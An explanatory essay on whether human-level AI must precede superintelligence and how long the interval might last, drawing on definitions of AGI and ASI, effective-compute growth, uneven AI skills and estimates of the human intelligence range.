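# Whether human-level AI comes before superhuman AI, and how long the interval between them would last

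## What AGI, ASI and takeoff mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people across nearly all of them. Researchers disagree about the exact definitions, but many arguments about AI assume that machines will first match people and later surpass them. The length of the interval between the first AGI and the first ASI depends on how fast AI improves and on how the two terms are defined.

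The topic raises three separate questions: whether AI has to go through a human-level stage, how long that stage would last, and why the answer matters. Governments and researchers would have a long time to study machines about as able as themselves if the stage lasted twenty years, but almost none if it lasted a week. Someone can be sure that a human-level stage is unavoidable and still have no idea how long it will last, or expect it to be over before anyone outside the laboratory notices.

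### The two-stage picture, from Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), with almost no separate human-level stage. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the latent intelligence of a human baby would probably cost many times as much, and a further small percentage would reach "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

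The better-known statement came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term still in use. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had dismissed the idea of a machine only as intelligent as a person on British television in 1962, because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build one, double the money would buy ultraintelligence. He offered no calculation for the factor of two, but his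 reply shows that he thought the human-level band was narrow, since a builder who could reach it would have good reason to spend more and go past it.

Good's argument leans heavily on his definition. The machine designs better machines because it already surpasses every human designer. A machine of average human ability is, on the face of it, just one more average designer, and nothing explosive follows from that. The philosopher David Chalmers closed this gap by splitting the story into more steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three grades:

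- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then has three premises, which are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought it would not be unreasonable to read "soon after" as "within years".

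In this scheme the interval has two parts, and Good's reasoning supports only the second, from AI+ to AI++. The first, from the average human to beyond the best one, needs its own support. For its timing, Chalmers appealed to the way computer technology always advances, which made it natural to think that AI+ would come soon. That extrapolation is fair, but it is a weaker kind of argument than Good's, so a long human-level stage, if there is one, would probably fall in this first part. Chalmers also noted that the whole scheme works only if intelligence is a real property, and if one system can meaningfully have more of it than another.

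In a later paper, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defined an intelligence explosion in one sentence: a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn. People often mix this up with a speed explosion, which needs no gain in intelligence at all. Suppose human-level AIs design computer chips, and chip speed doubles with every two years of work as the AIs experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs now run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

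2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so on paper there are infinitely many doublings inside four years. Physics would stop the series well before that. The example is useful because the designers at the end are no cleverer than the designers at the start. Either explosion could happen without the other, as Chalmers notes, though each would feed the other if both were under way.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "takeoff" for the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading guide to the book, lists the stages he described. After reaching human level, an AI reaches the "crossover", the point from which it supplies most of the inputs to further growth in its own intelligence. Later, a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilization, and finally it reaches "strong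 superintelligence". A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one as little as minutes.

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a section of the French AI safety centre's textbook, uses the word differently. There it means how quickly AI becomes dramatically more powerful than today's systems and changes society, with no human-level starting point. A takeoff over months or years is "slow" in the textbook but "moderate" for Bostrom, so two people who both expect a two-year transition can sound as if they disagree. The textbook also usefully separates speed from continuity, which is whether progress follows a smooth trend or comes in surprising jumps. A takeoff can be both fast and continuous if growth keeps steepening along a predictable curve. Speed and continuity are both different from timelines, which are about how long advanced AI takes to arrive.

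Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Only the third form requires an individual mind that is better than a person at thinking, rather than just faster minds or more of them. Whether a large, fast population of AGIs already counts as ASI therefore depends partly on which form one means.

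### Where to put the two marks

Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), published in June and revised in November, describes four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Shane Legg, one of its fourteen authors, coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 without knowing that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper.

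They define AGI as a system at median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. At a minimum, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Ten thousand experts working for ten years is 100,000 person-years, so the minimum is something like doing better in a year than a whole research field does in a decade.

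The definition fixes people's tools at 2010 because any standard relative to humans rises as better tools let people do more. In the extreme case, people could pass every test for ASI by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against this test because it might set a much higher bar, and because readers could easily forget that it still takes people to get work out of an ASI that people find worthwhile.

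To back up these loose descriptions, they borrow the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence. It is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can compute it, but they use it to treat intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and ASI lie far apart, and conclude that they need no precise thresholds. That seems right for discussing routes from AGI to ASI, but less so for discussing timing, because measuring the interval requires defining where it starts and ends.

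An earlier Google DeepMind scale shows how much the upper mark can move. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate general systems by the minimum performance they reach on most non-physical tasks:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
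| 3. Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Artificial superintelligence | Better than 100% of humans |

Genewein and colleagues take Level 2 as their AGI, so both groups start the interval at about the same point, but they end it at different points. Level 5 compares the machine with individuals, including the best individual in each field, while the 2026 definition compares it with organisations. A system that beats the best living chemist at chemistry and the best living lawyer at law, but can't yet outdo ten thousand chemists working together, would end the interval on the 2023 scale but not on the 2026 definition. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between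 their AGI and their ASI.

Definitions of AGI, the start of the interval, also vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a threshold that Morris and colleagues place nearest to Level 4. An interval that starts there leaves out the progress from the median to the 99th percentile. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), divides AGI into three grades. Weak AGI performs at average human level, partial AGI performs most tasks at expert level, and full AGI handles roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. The term "human-level" is also ambiguous about cost, as the research project AI Impacts (2014) points out, because it can mean matching a person at any price or at a price that competes with the person's wage.

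Definitions also differ in which humans they compare machines with. The percentiles in the 2023 scale refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a machine's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google DeepMind proposal, uses a broader group. It would give the same tests to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tests cover ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and produce a profile showing where the system ranks among those adults on each.

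The two groups are much the same for everyday skills but very different for programming. The median adult doesn't program, so a machine could pass the median of the general sample long before it passed the median programmer. The word "most" also matters, because a system can reach the median on most tasks and still be hopeless at, say, learning something new over several weeks. Burnell and colleagues would count that as a significant weakness, since the stronger profiles they describe put the system above the median, or at the 99th percentile, on all ten faculties.

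Some people would drop the AGI threshold altogether. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI abilities will not all arrive at once and that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI. A system could threaten national security yet not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. They would have governments watch directly for sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. They find superintelligence a more useful term because there would be little dispute about whether a system vastly better than people at virtually everything qualifies. If they are right, the end of the interval is fairly definite but its start is unclear, so a forecast of its length can be off by years because of how AGI is defined, even if it is right about the technology.

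### Effective compute

Researchers who try to put numbers on AI progress often use effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computation, that counts as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues build their estimate of its growth from three yearly factors. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, developers spend about 2.5 times more on computation, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient:

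1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, which is a doubling about every three and a half months and a factor of a thousand over three years.

These factors may not all keep growing. If spending levelled off, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year. If hardware stalled too, better algorithms alone would still multiply it by 3 a year. Nobody has a reliable formula for predicting ability from effective compute. Genewein and colleagues list how increases in scale translate into capabilities as the main uncertainty about the route that relies on scaling.

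### Whether a human-level stage must exist

Under these definitions, every ASI is also an AGI, because a system that exceeds people at virtually all tasks can also do what a median person does at most of them. The first AGI therefore can't arrive later than the first ASI, though the two could arrive at the same time, making the interval zero.

That is a point about words, and it doesn't show that the world will ever contain a machine of roughly human ability. Developers release models in steps, and one step could in principle take a system from below the median person on some important tasks to above the experts on nearly all. The substantive question is whether any system would stay near human level for a meaningful time. Good's factor of two is an early guess at this. Effective compute can be used to restate it, as an illustration. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If getting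 from the median person to beyond the best expert takes ten times as much, the crossing lasts a year; if it takes ten thousand times as much, it lasts four. This calculation assumes a single band to cross, with the machine below it at first and above it later. That doesn't fit very well with a machine that is far better than people at some skills and far worse at others.

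## Why an AI that matches people at every skill would exceed them at most

A machine's skills don't all reach human level at the same time. Katja Grace's *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) pointed out that if they improve at different rates, an AI will be far past human level at many of them by the time it has the full set of human skills. Grace's example was arithmetic, at which any human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people. The term "human-level" suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing, but if a machine were at least as good as a person in every way, most people would call it extremely superhuman.

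The unevenness is easy to find outside arithmetic. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner described models from the previous year that answered about half the questions on a test of PhD-level science but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Researchers call this pattern "jaggedness".

Grace's argument assumes that skills reach human level at different times, and that the early ones keep improving while the late ones catch up. Both assumptions are plainly true for arithmetic. How far ahead the early skills get depends on how much later the others reach human level.

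### An example with ten skills

Suppose everything people do takes ten skills. An AI reaches human level at one more skill each year, from year 1 to year 10, and passes the best humans at each skill three years after reaching human level at it.

In year 10 the machine reaches human level at the last of the ten skills. By then it has passed the best humans at the skills that reached human level in years 1 to 7, and it is between human level and the best humans at two more. The first machine that is at least human-level at every skill is therefore superhuman at seven of the ten. It passes the best humans at the last skill in year 13, so if ASI means beating the best individual at all ten, the interval is three years.

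Now suppose someone else says that AGI has arrived once a machine reaches human level at six skills. Nothing about the technology changes, but the interval more than doubles:

| AGI means human level at | Year AGI arrives | Skills already superhuman | Skills still below human level | Years until ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 skills | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 of 10 skills | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| All 10 skills | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

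Under the strictest definition, the slowest skills determine both dates. If a breakthrough made the machine superhuman at the first nine skills in year 2, AGI would still come in year 10 and ASI in year 13. Impressive progress at what AI already does well is therefore weak evidence about either date, unless it also helps with what AI does badly.

The skill that delays AGI doesn't have to be the one that delays ASI. Say the fifth skill reaches human level in year 5 as before, but the best humans are so good at it that the machine then needs twelve years instead of three to pass them. AGI still comes in year 10, but ASI now comes in year 17, and the interval grows from three years to seven. Under the strict definition, the interval runs from the date the last skill reaches human level to the date the last skill passes the best humans. It can't be shorter than the time the last skill to reach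 human level then takes to pass the best humans.

The spread between skills has no effect on the strict interval. If the ten skills arrived six months apart instead of a year apart, AGI would come in year 5 with four superhuman skills. If all ten arrived on the same day, it would come with none. In both cases ASI would follow three years later. Grace's argument is therefore about what the first AGI would be like, and it gives little indication of how soon ASI would follow. The machine exceeds people at most skills only if the gap between early and late skills is long compared with the time a skill takes to cross the human range. The gap has been long so far, since machines passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s and still lacked some ordinary office skills in early 2026.

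### How weak definitions make takeoff look longer

The definitions in use differ about as much as the rows of the table. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, collects several. "High-level machine intelligence", common in expert surveys, can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. "Top human-expert dominating AI" matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, the weaker milestone would fall around year 6 and the stronger one around year 13, the same time as ASI. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same machines could therefore report intervals of seven years and zero because they use different definitions.

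Genewein and colleagues define AGI as managing "most" cognitive tasks and ASI as managing "virtually all", so for part of the interval between them, the machine still falls short of the median person at something. They also accept Grace's conclusion, and write that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks.

Even the order of the two events depends on how they are defined. If ASI only required beating the best humans at six skills out of ten, it would arrive in year 9, a year before a machine that matched people at all ten. Under the usual definitions, AGI comes first because it requires less breadth than ASI.

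Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version in mind, which makes their takeoff forecasts longer than they would be under a stricter definition. For example, the policy writer Dean Ball called Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, basically AGI. Cotra replied in her newsletter in January 2026 that it could not yet run a profitable vending machine, and that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. If two people both expect ASI in 2031, but one dates AGI from Opus 4.5 and the other expects it in 2029, the first believes takeoff will last about five years and the second believes it will last two.

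Cotra prefers to forecast a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems and machinery that could keep reproducing themselves if all humans died. They would have to do everything from repairing power stations to mining quartz and etching chips, so strength in some skills couldn't make up for lacking another. In January 2026, Cotra thought this milestone would more likely than not be reached within ten years. It also depends on how widely companies deploy AI and robots, so it could come well after the necessary abilities exist.

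Under a strict definition, one unimportant skill can keep AI from counting as human-level. AI Impacts gives the example of a few customers who prefer human waiters. If the definition required AI to replace people in every economically useful skill, those customers would keep it from ever being met, even though their preference would matter very little. Surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem by excluding tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. But someone still has to choose which of the remaining skills to include, and that choice depends on why they want to know whether AI has reached human level.

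### Superhuman at a few skills that matter

AI Impacts rejected a looser definition, which would call an AI human-level if it were competitive with a human despite having some superhuman talents and some gaps. It did so because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman by that standard. But it also warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies as human-level.

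The claim here is stronger than Grace's, namely that the consequences people fear or hope for may need only some of the ten skills. Toner suggests replacing "AGI" with specific milestones, including fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, self-sufficient AI and AI that deserves moral consideration. There is no reason for these to arrive together. If AI research requires only the five skills that arrive in years 1 to 5, the machine surpasses the best human researchers in year 8, two years before it matches people at everything. If its research then speeds up work on the other skills, AGI and ASI both come earlier than they otherwise would.

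Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more careful version of the claim in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). They treat a level of AGI as a floor of general ability, with spikes above it in particular skills. They think systems with high enough spikes in the right skills could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI. They also think a very low floor limits what the spikes can do, since even brilliant mathematics is of little use without a minimum of memory and planning.

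An AI's strongest skills can make up for some of its weaknesses. Chess programs overtook the best players by searching enormous numbers of positions, probably while grandmasters were still better at judging any single position. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls this kind of substitution a "capability contortion". For instance, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of its earlier work each time it starts.

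Substitution also fails in odd ways. Go programs that beat the best professionals had a blind spot that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on abilities that AI tests tend to miss, describes a model that kept failing at a chess endgame problem. The model was superhuman at programming and had already loaded chess software that could have checked its positions, but it didn't use the software to check them. The paper attributes this to weak metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

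That failure counts against the simple version of the argument, in which AI research needs only skills that AI acquires early. Knowing when an approach isn't working is a large part of research, and AI may well acquire that skill late. The claim seems safest for bounded work such as finding software vulnerabilities or proving theorems, where superhuman ability in one skill can be enough to do most of the job.

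### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler went further and argued that the world could have superintelligent abilities of every kind without a single machine that resembles a person. Developers would build AI services that each perform some task, such as translation, chip design, or the development of new services. Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services", and explained in a talk at EA Global (2018) that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

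AI research is a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training methods, building tests and searching for better network structures. Developers automate these tasks one at a time, and had begun to by 2019. Each automated task makes new AI services faster to build, and the range of services gradually approaches everything that people can do. No step requires a machine that is good at everything or one that rewrites itself.

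Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, because all of it helps to translate text correctly. The system would exceed every human translator, but its job would still be to translate text, which would not require it to plan a career or run a company.

He also distinguished learning from competence. People naturally treat the two as one thing because a person learns a job and does it with the same brain. AI developers, however, usually run a learning algorithm in one place and release a finished system that no longer contains it. If another service can quickly produce a system that already knows a new trade, whether "the AI" can learn that trade like a person may be the wrong question.

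In the ten-skill example, Drexler's world could have ten separate systems with one skill each. None of them would ever be an AGI, but together they would match people at everything in year 10 and beat them at everything in year 13. There is an interval to measure only if the collection counts as one system. Genewein and colleagues allow an ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a sufficiently integrated set of services could probably qualify under their definition. Drexler expected broad superintelligent services to come before superintelligent agents, or at least thought they readily could. If they did, people watching only for a humanlike agent would miss the whole transition.

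Developers have since put most of their effort into single models that write code, translate and do mathematics, so the picture of many specialists looks less natural than it did in 2019. Drexler also assumed that advances in AI will allow the gradual automation of all human tasks. People who expect the last few skills to be very hard to automate would reject that premise, and his argument gives them little reason to change their minds. But it does show that AI could logically become superhuman at every task without an individual human-level system coming first.

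### Whether skills rise together

The main objection to this argument is that the ten-skill timetable may be artificial. A language model's skills come from the same training data, the same computing power and largely the same methods, so they might reach human level at roughly the same time. The first AGI might then be fairly humanlike.

Psychologists have debated a similar question for over a century. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern appears if each test draws on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap.

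Skills correlate even more strongly in language models than in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in models' scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number per model predicts its results on 39 benchmarks very well. Another Epoch AI analysis, of 17 benchmarks, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, so a model that ranks high in one area tends to rank high in others.

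The correlations are high partly because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tried to address this by analysing models period by period on four benchmarks. The general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024 onwards, when models trained for long chains of reasoning appeared. The drop would fit a growing split between reasoning and recall, but it is weak evidence at most, because the earlier group had only eight models and the later one four.

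More fundamentally, even strong correlations can't settle the matter, because they measure whether models that are better at one skill are also better at another, not how close either skill is to human level. Suppose all ten skills in the example improve by the same amount every year. The correlation between any two skills across successive models is then 1, and one general factor explains all the variation between models. Yet the machine still reaches human level at its first skill nine years before its last.

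Actual AI systems are uneven in roughly this way. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) found that systems differed in overall ability but had profiles of much the same shape. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities in nearly every system, and planning, instrumental reasoning and keeping track of objects were among the weakest. The stronger systems did not have noticeably flatter profiles, which suggests that models' abilities are not evening out as they improve.

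The correlation evidence is also limited to skills that have good tests. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Learning and metacognition are among the weaknesses that critics of current AI mention most.

### Measuring the unevenness

To find out whether skills are converging on human level, one has to compare each of them with people. Morris and colleagues propose a simple way to do it. For each task, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

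z = (x − μ) / σ

Extreme z-scores are capped, for instance at 3 in either direction. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of a model's capped z-scores across tasks. It is zero for a model that beats people, or trails them, by the same margin on every task.

Their worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles:

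| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly the top 3% of human contestants at mathematics and the bottom 16% of people at the puzzles. One generation later, the puzzle score passed the human average and the index fell by about 0.6. This seems to support the objection that unevenness is temporary.

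But the tests produce some of the smoothing. The AIME has fifteen questions, and the human average is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50. A perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57. Any model that gets everything right therefore has a jaggedness index of about 0.47, however uneven its real abilities are. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to the top of the mathematics scale, where further progress hardly changes the score. As Genewein and colleagues note, AI has since produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and no contest score can reflect that. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, and two tasks would be too few to show a trend.

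They expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced AI might train itself to remove its weak points. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives a general reason to agree with them. Human abilities are a specialised set shaped by evolutionary pressures, and there is no reason for the best machines to have the same mix.

Toner adds some practical reasons. Developers can train a model hard on tasks whose answers they can check quickly, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy. A codebase is text that a model can read in full, while a university administrator's job depends on outdated documents, awkward software and knowing whom to call. Some work must withstand people trying to trick the system, and some is physical. Toner is open to the possibility that automated AI research will remove these weaknesses, and thinks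 that even if they last for years, AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things.

The objection may be strongest when applied to AI's weaknesses rather than its strengths. *Cognitive Dark Matter* suggests that a handful of missing abilities, such as metacognition and flexible thinking, underlie many separate failures. If so, one advance could bring several late skills at once. Suppose the last four skills in the example all depend on the same missing ability, and developers supply it in year 7. AGI in the strict sense then arrives in year 7 instead of year 10, with four superhuman skills instead of seven, and ASI arrives in year 10. For someone who declared AGI at six skills, the interval shrinks from seven years to four, but under the strict definition it is still three years.

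## Whether anything would hold AI at human level

The interval would be long if progress slowed sharply once machines had caught up with people. This could happen if the gap between ordinary and exceptional people is larger than it looks, so that a machine needs years to cross it, or if current training methods have a ceiling close to the level of the people whose work the machine learns from.

### From an ordinary person to Einstein

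In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a diagram of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. He places the last two close together, though in everyday life they seem to mark opposite ends of the scale. He argues that their brains have the same parts and differ by minor genetic tweaks at most, while both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee's brain.

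Cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had grown up with science fiction that put planet-sized computers at that end of the scale. He admits that fiction isn't evidence. He has a better reason to expect that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's, which is that people evolved to hunt and argue over meat and are bad at using their brains for anything else. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person could have 5,760 of them in a month of sixteen-hour days, but nobody comes near that number.

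Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the train of AI progress "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes a blunter version, in which AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, but is beyond the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

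It is hard to dispute that minds much better than ours are possible. Genewein and colleagues list the known limits on any intelligent system, such as the speed of light, the minimum energy that computation needs and the existence of problems that no program can solve. None of these has any obvious connection with how clever people are. It is a separate claim that getting AI from the level of an ordinary person to that of an exceptional one takes little work. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because reaching Einstein's level could take a lot of work even if intelligence can go far beyond it.

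Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) disputes the second claim. It describes a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. The slow ones are slow because a part, such as the fuel tank, is broken. Repairing one takes only an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car. Someone building a first car, still slower than any in the yard, might expect it to go fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour, but it contains none of that design work and might take two centuries to match a repaired car.

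People may differ in a similar way. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, then the size of that variation depends on how fast mutations appear and how fast natural selection removes them. Slow and brilliant people would then have nearly identical brains even if a better brain were very hard to design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and that AI passed the level of dead humans years ago without quickly surpassing living ones.

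This removes an argument that the range is narrow, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives some evidence for a wide range. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the undergraduate mathematics contest called the Putnam, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Machines also took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess.

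The figures for people measure output, though, and a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in output. The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that this happens near the top of the human range, where someone slightly better than everyone else at seeing deep connections can solve certain research problems much faster than anyone else. If so, Shockley's factor of ten is compatible with Yudkowsky's diagram.

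One of Grace's readers asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of a single design. Grace thought this would be strange, because the best AI at any moment is the best that people know how to build, and nobody would have a good design but build only broken copies of it. Language models have made the idea less strange, because developers get much of their progress by training broadly the same design with more computation. The width of the human range for AI therefore now depends largely on how much more computation it takes to cross it.

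Yudkowsky's diagram can also lead people to extrapolate from the other side. If a fairly small change in the brain separates apes from a species that reached the Moon, another small change might make as large a difference. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, replies that the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is a zero-to-one difference that can't be repeated. Humans acquired symbolic language and began to accumulate technology, but individual humans are not better than chimpanzees at everything, since chimpanzees have better working memory. A language model starts out with human language and a good deal of accumulated knowledge, so it can't gain them a second time. It could still gain something else that people lack, but the history of apes doesn't show how valuable that would be.

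The line also mixes how well a system does things with how many things it can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, notes that narrow AI ranks below people on such scales even when it beats them at its task, because it can do so few tasks. The argument about Einstein therefore makes more sense when applied to one skill at a time.

### How a new model could skip the human range

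Even if progress never pauses, people see it in steps, because each new model is a jump from the last. Suppose that for some skill, matching the median person takes 1,000 units of effective compute and matching the best person takes 10,000, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

If each model has ten times the effective compute of the one before, a new model comes out every year and one of them always lands in the range. If each has a hundred times as much, a new model comes out every two years and the range is easy to miss:

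| Step between models | Effective compute of successive models | Model inside the range | Time as the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 200; 2,000; 20,000 | 2,000 | 1 year |
| Hundredfold | 200; 20,000 | None | None |
| Hundredfold | 50; 5,000; 500,000 | 5,000 | 2 years |

In the second row, the first model to match the median person also beats the best person. If the same happened for every skill, AGI and ASI (meaning AI better than any individual) would arrive on the same day. The third row differs from the second only in where the sequence starts, but there people have two years with a model in the human range.

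Bigger steps don't shorten the average stay. Let *w* be the width of the range and *s* the size of a step, both counted in factors of ten, and let *g* be the number of factors of ten gained per year. On average *w*/*s* models land in the range, and each is the best available for *s*/*g* years:

(w / s) × (s / g) = w / g

The interval averages one year for both step sizes. It is always one year with tenfold steps, but with hundredfold steps it is equally likely to be two years or zero.

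A complete skip is less likely than the second row suggests, partly because large developers now release models every few months. At tenfold growth a year, each quarterly release would be about 1.8 times the previous one, so four of them would fall within the range. A model also passes through lower levels during training. A run that ends at 20,000 units is between 1,000 and 10,000 from about 5% of the way through until halfway. If the run takes three months, its developer has something like a human-range model for about six weeks, though the public never sees it and the developer may not test it.

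The range may also be wider than one factor of ten. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) estimates that a tenfold increase moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a human profession. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a million people is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so going from the median to that level would take almost four factors of ten. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a forum post, gives a much narrower range, with about two factors of ten between three standard deviations below average and three above. At that rate, going from the median to the best of a million would take about 1.6 factors of ten. The two estimates use different populations, and neither rests on much data. With tenfold growth each year, the first implies about four years and the second a little over a year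 and a half. A hundredfold step could skip the range entirely only under the second estimate.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, provides a third figure. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. This figure measures the range of tasks AI can do, so it includes the lag between early and late skills as well as the improvement within each skill.

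The growth rate is no more certain than the width. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI found estimates of yearly software progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and it doesn't put much trust in any of them. If hardware and spending grow as Genewein and colleagues assume, AI would cross a tenfold range in about twenty months at the lowest estimate and about four months at the highest.

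### Running out of human text

All of this assumes that more effective compute keeps producing more ability. The most familiar reason to doubt this is that language models learn by predicting text that people wrote. Genewein and colleagues describe a "data wall", where developers' models grow faster than the supply of new text worth training on, and one estimate is that high-quality text will run out this decade. Even with enough text, a perfect imitator of human writing would write like a human, so more text and computation might only bring a model closer to the people it copies.

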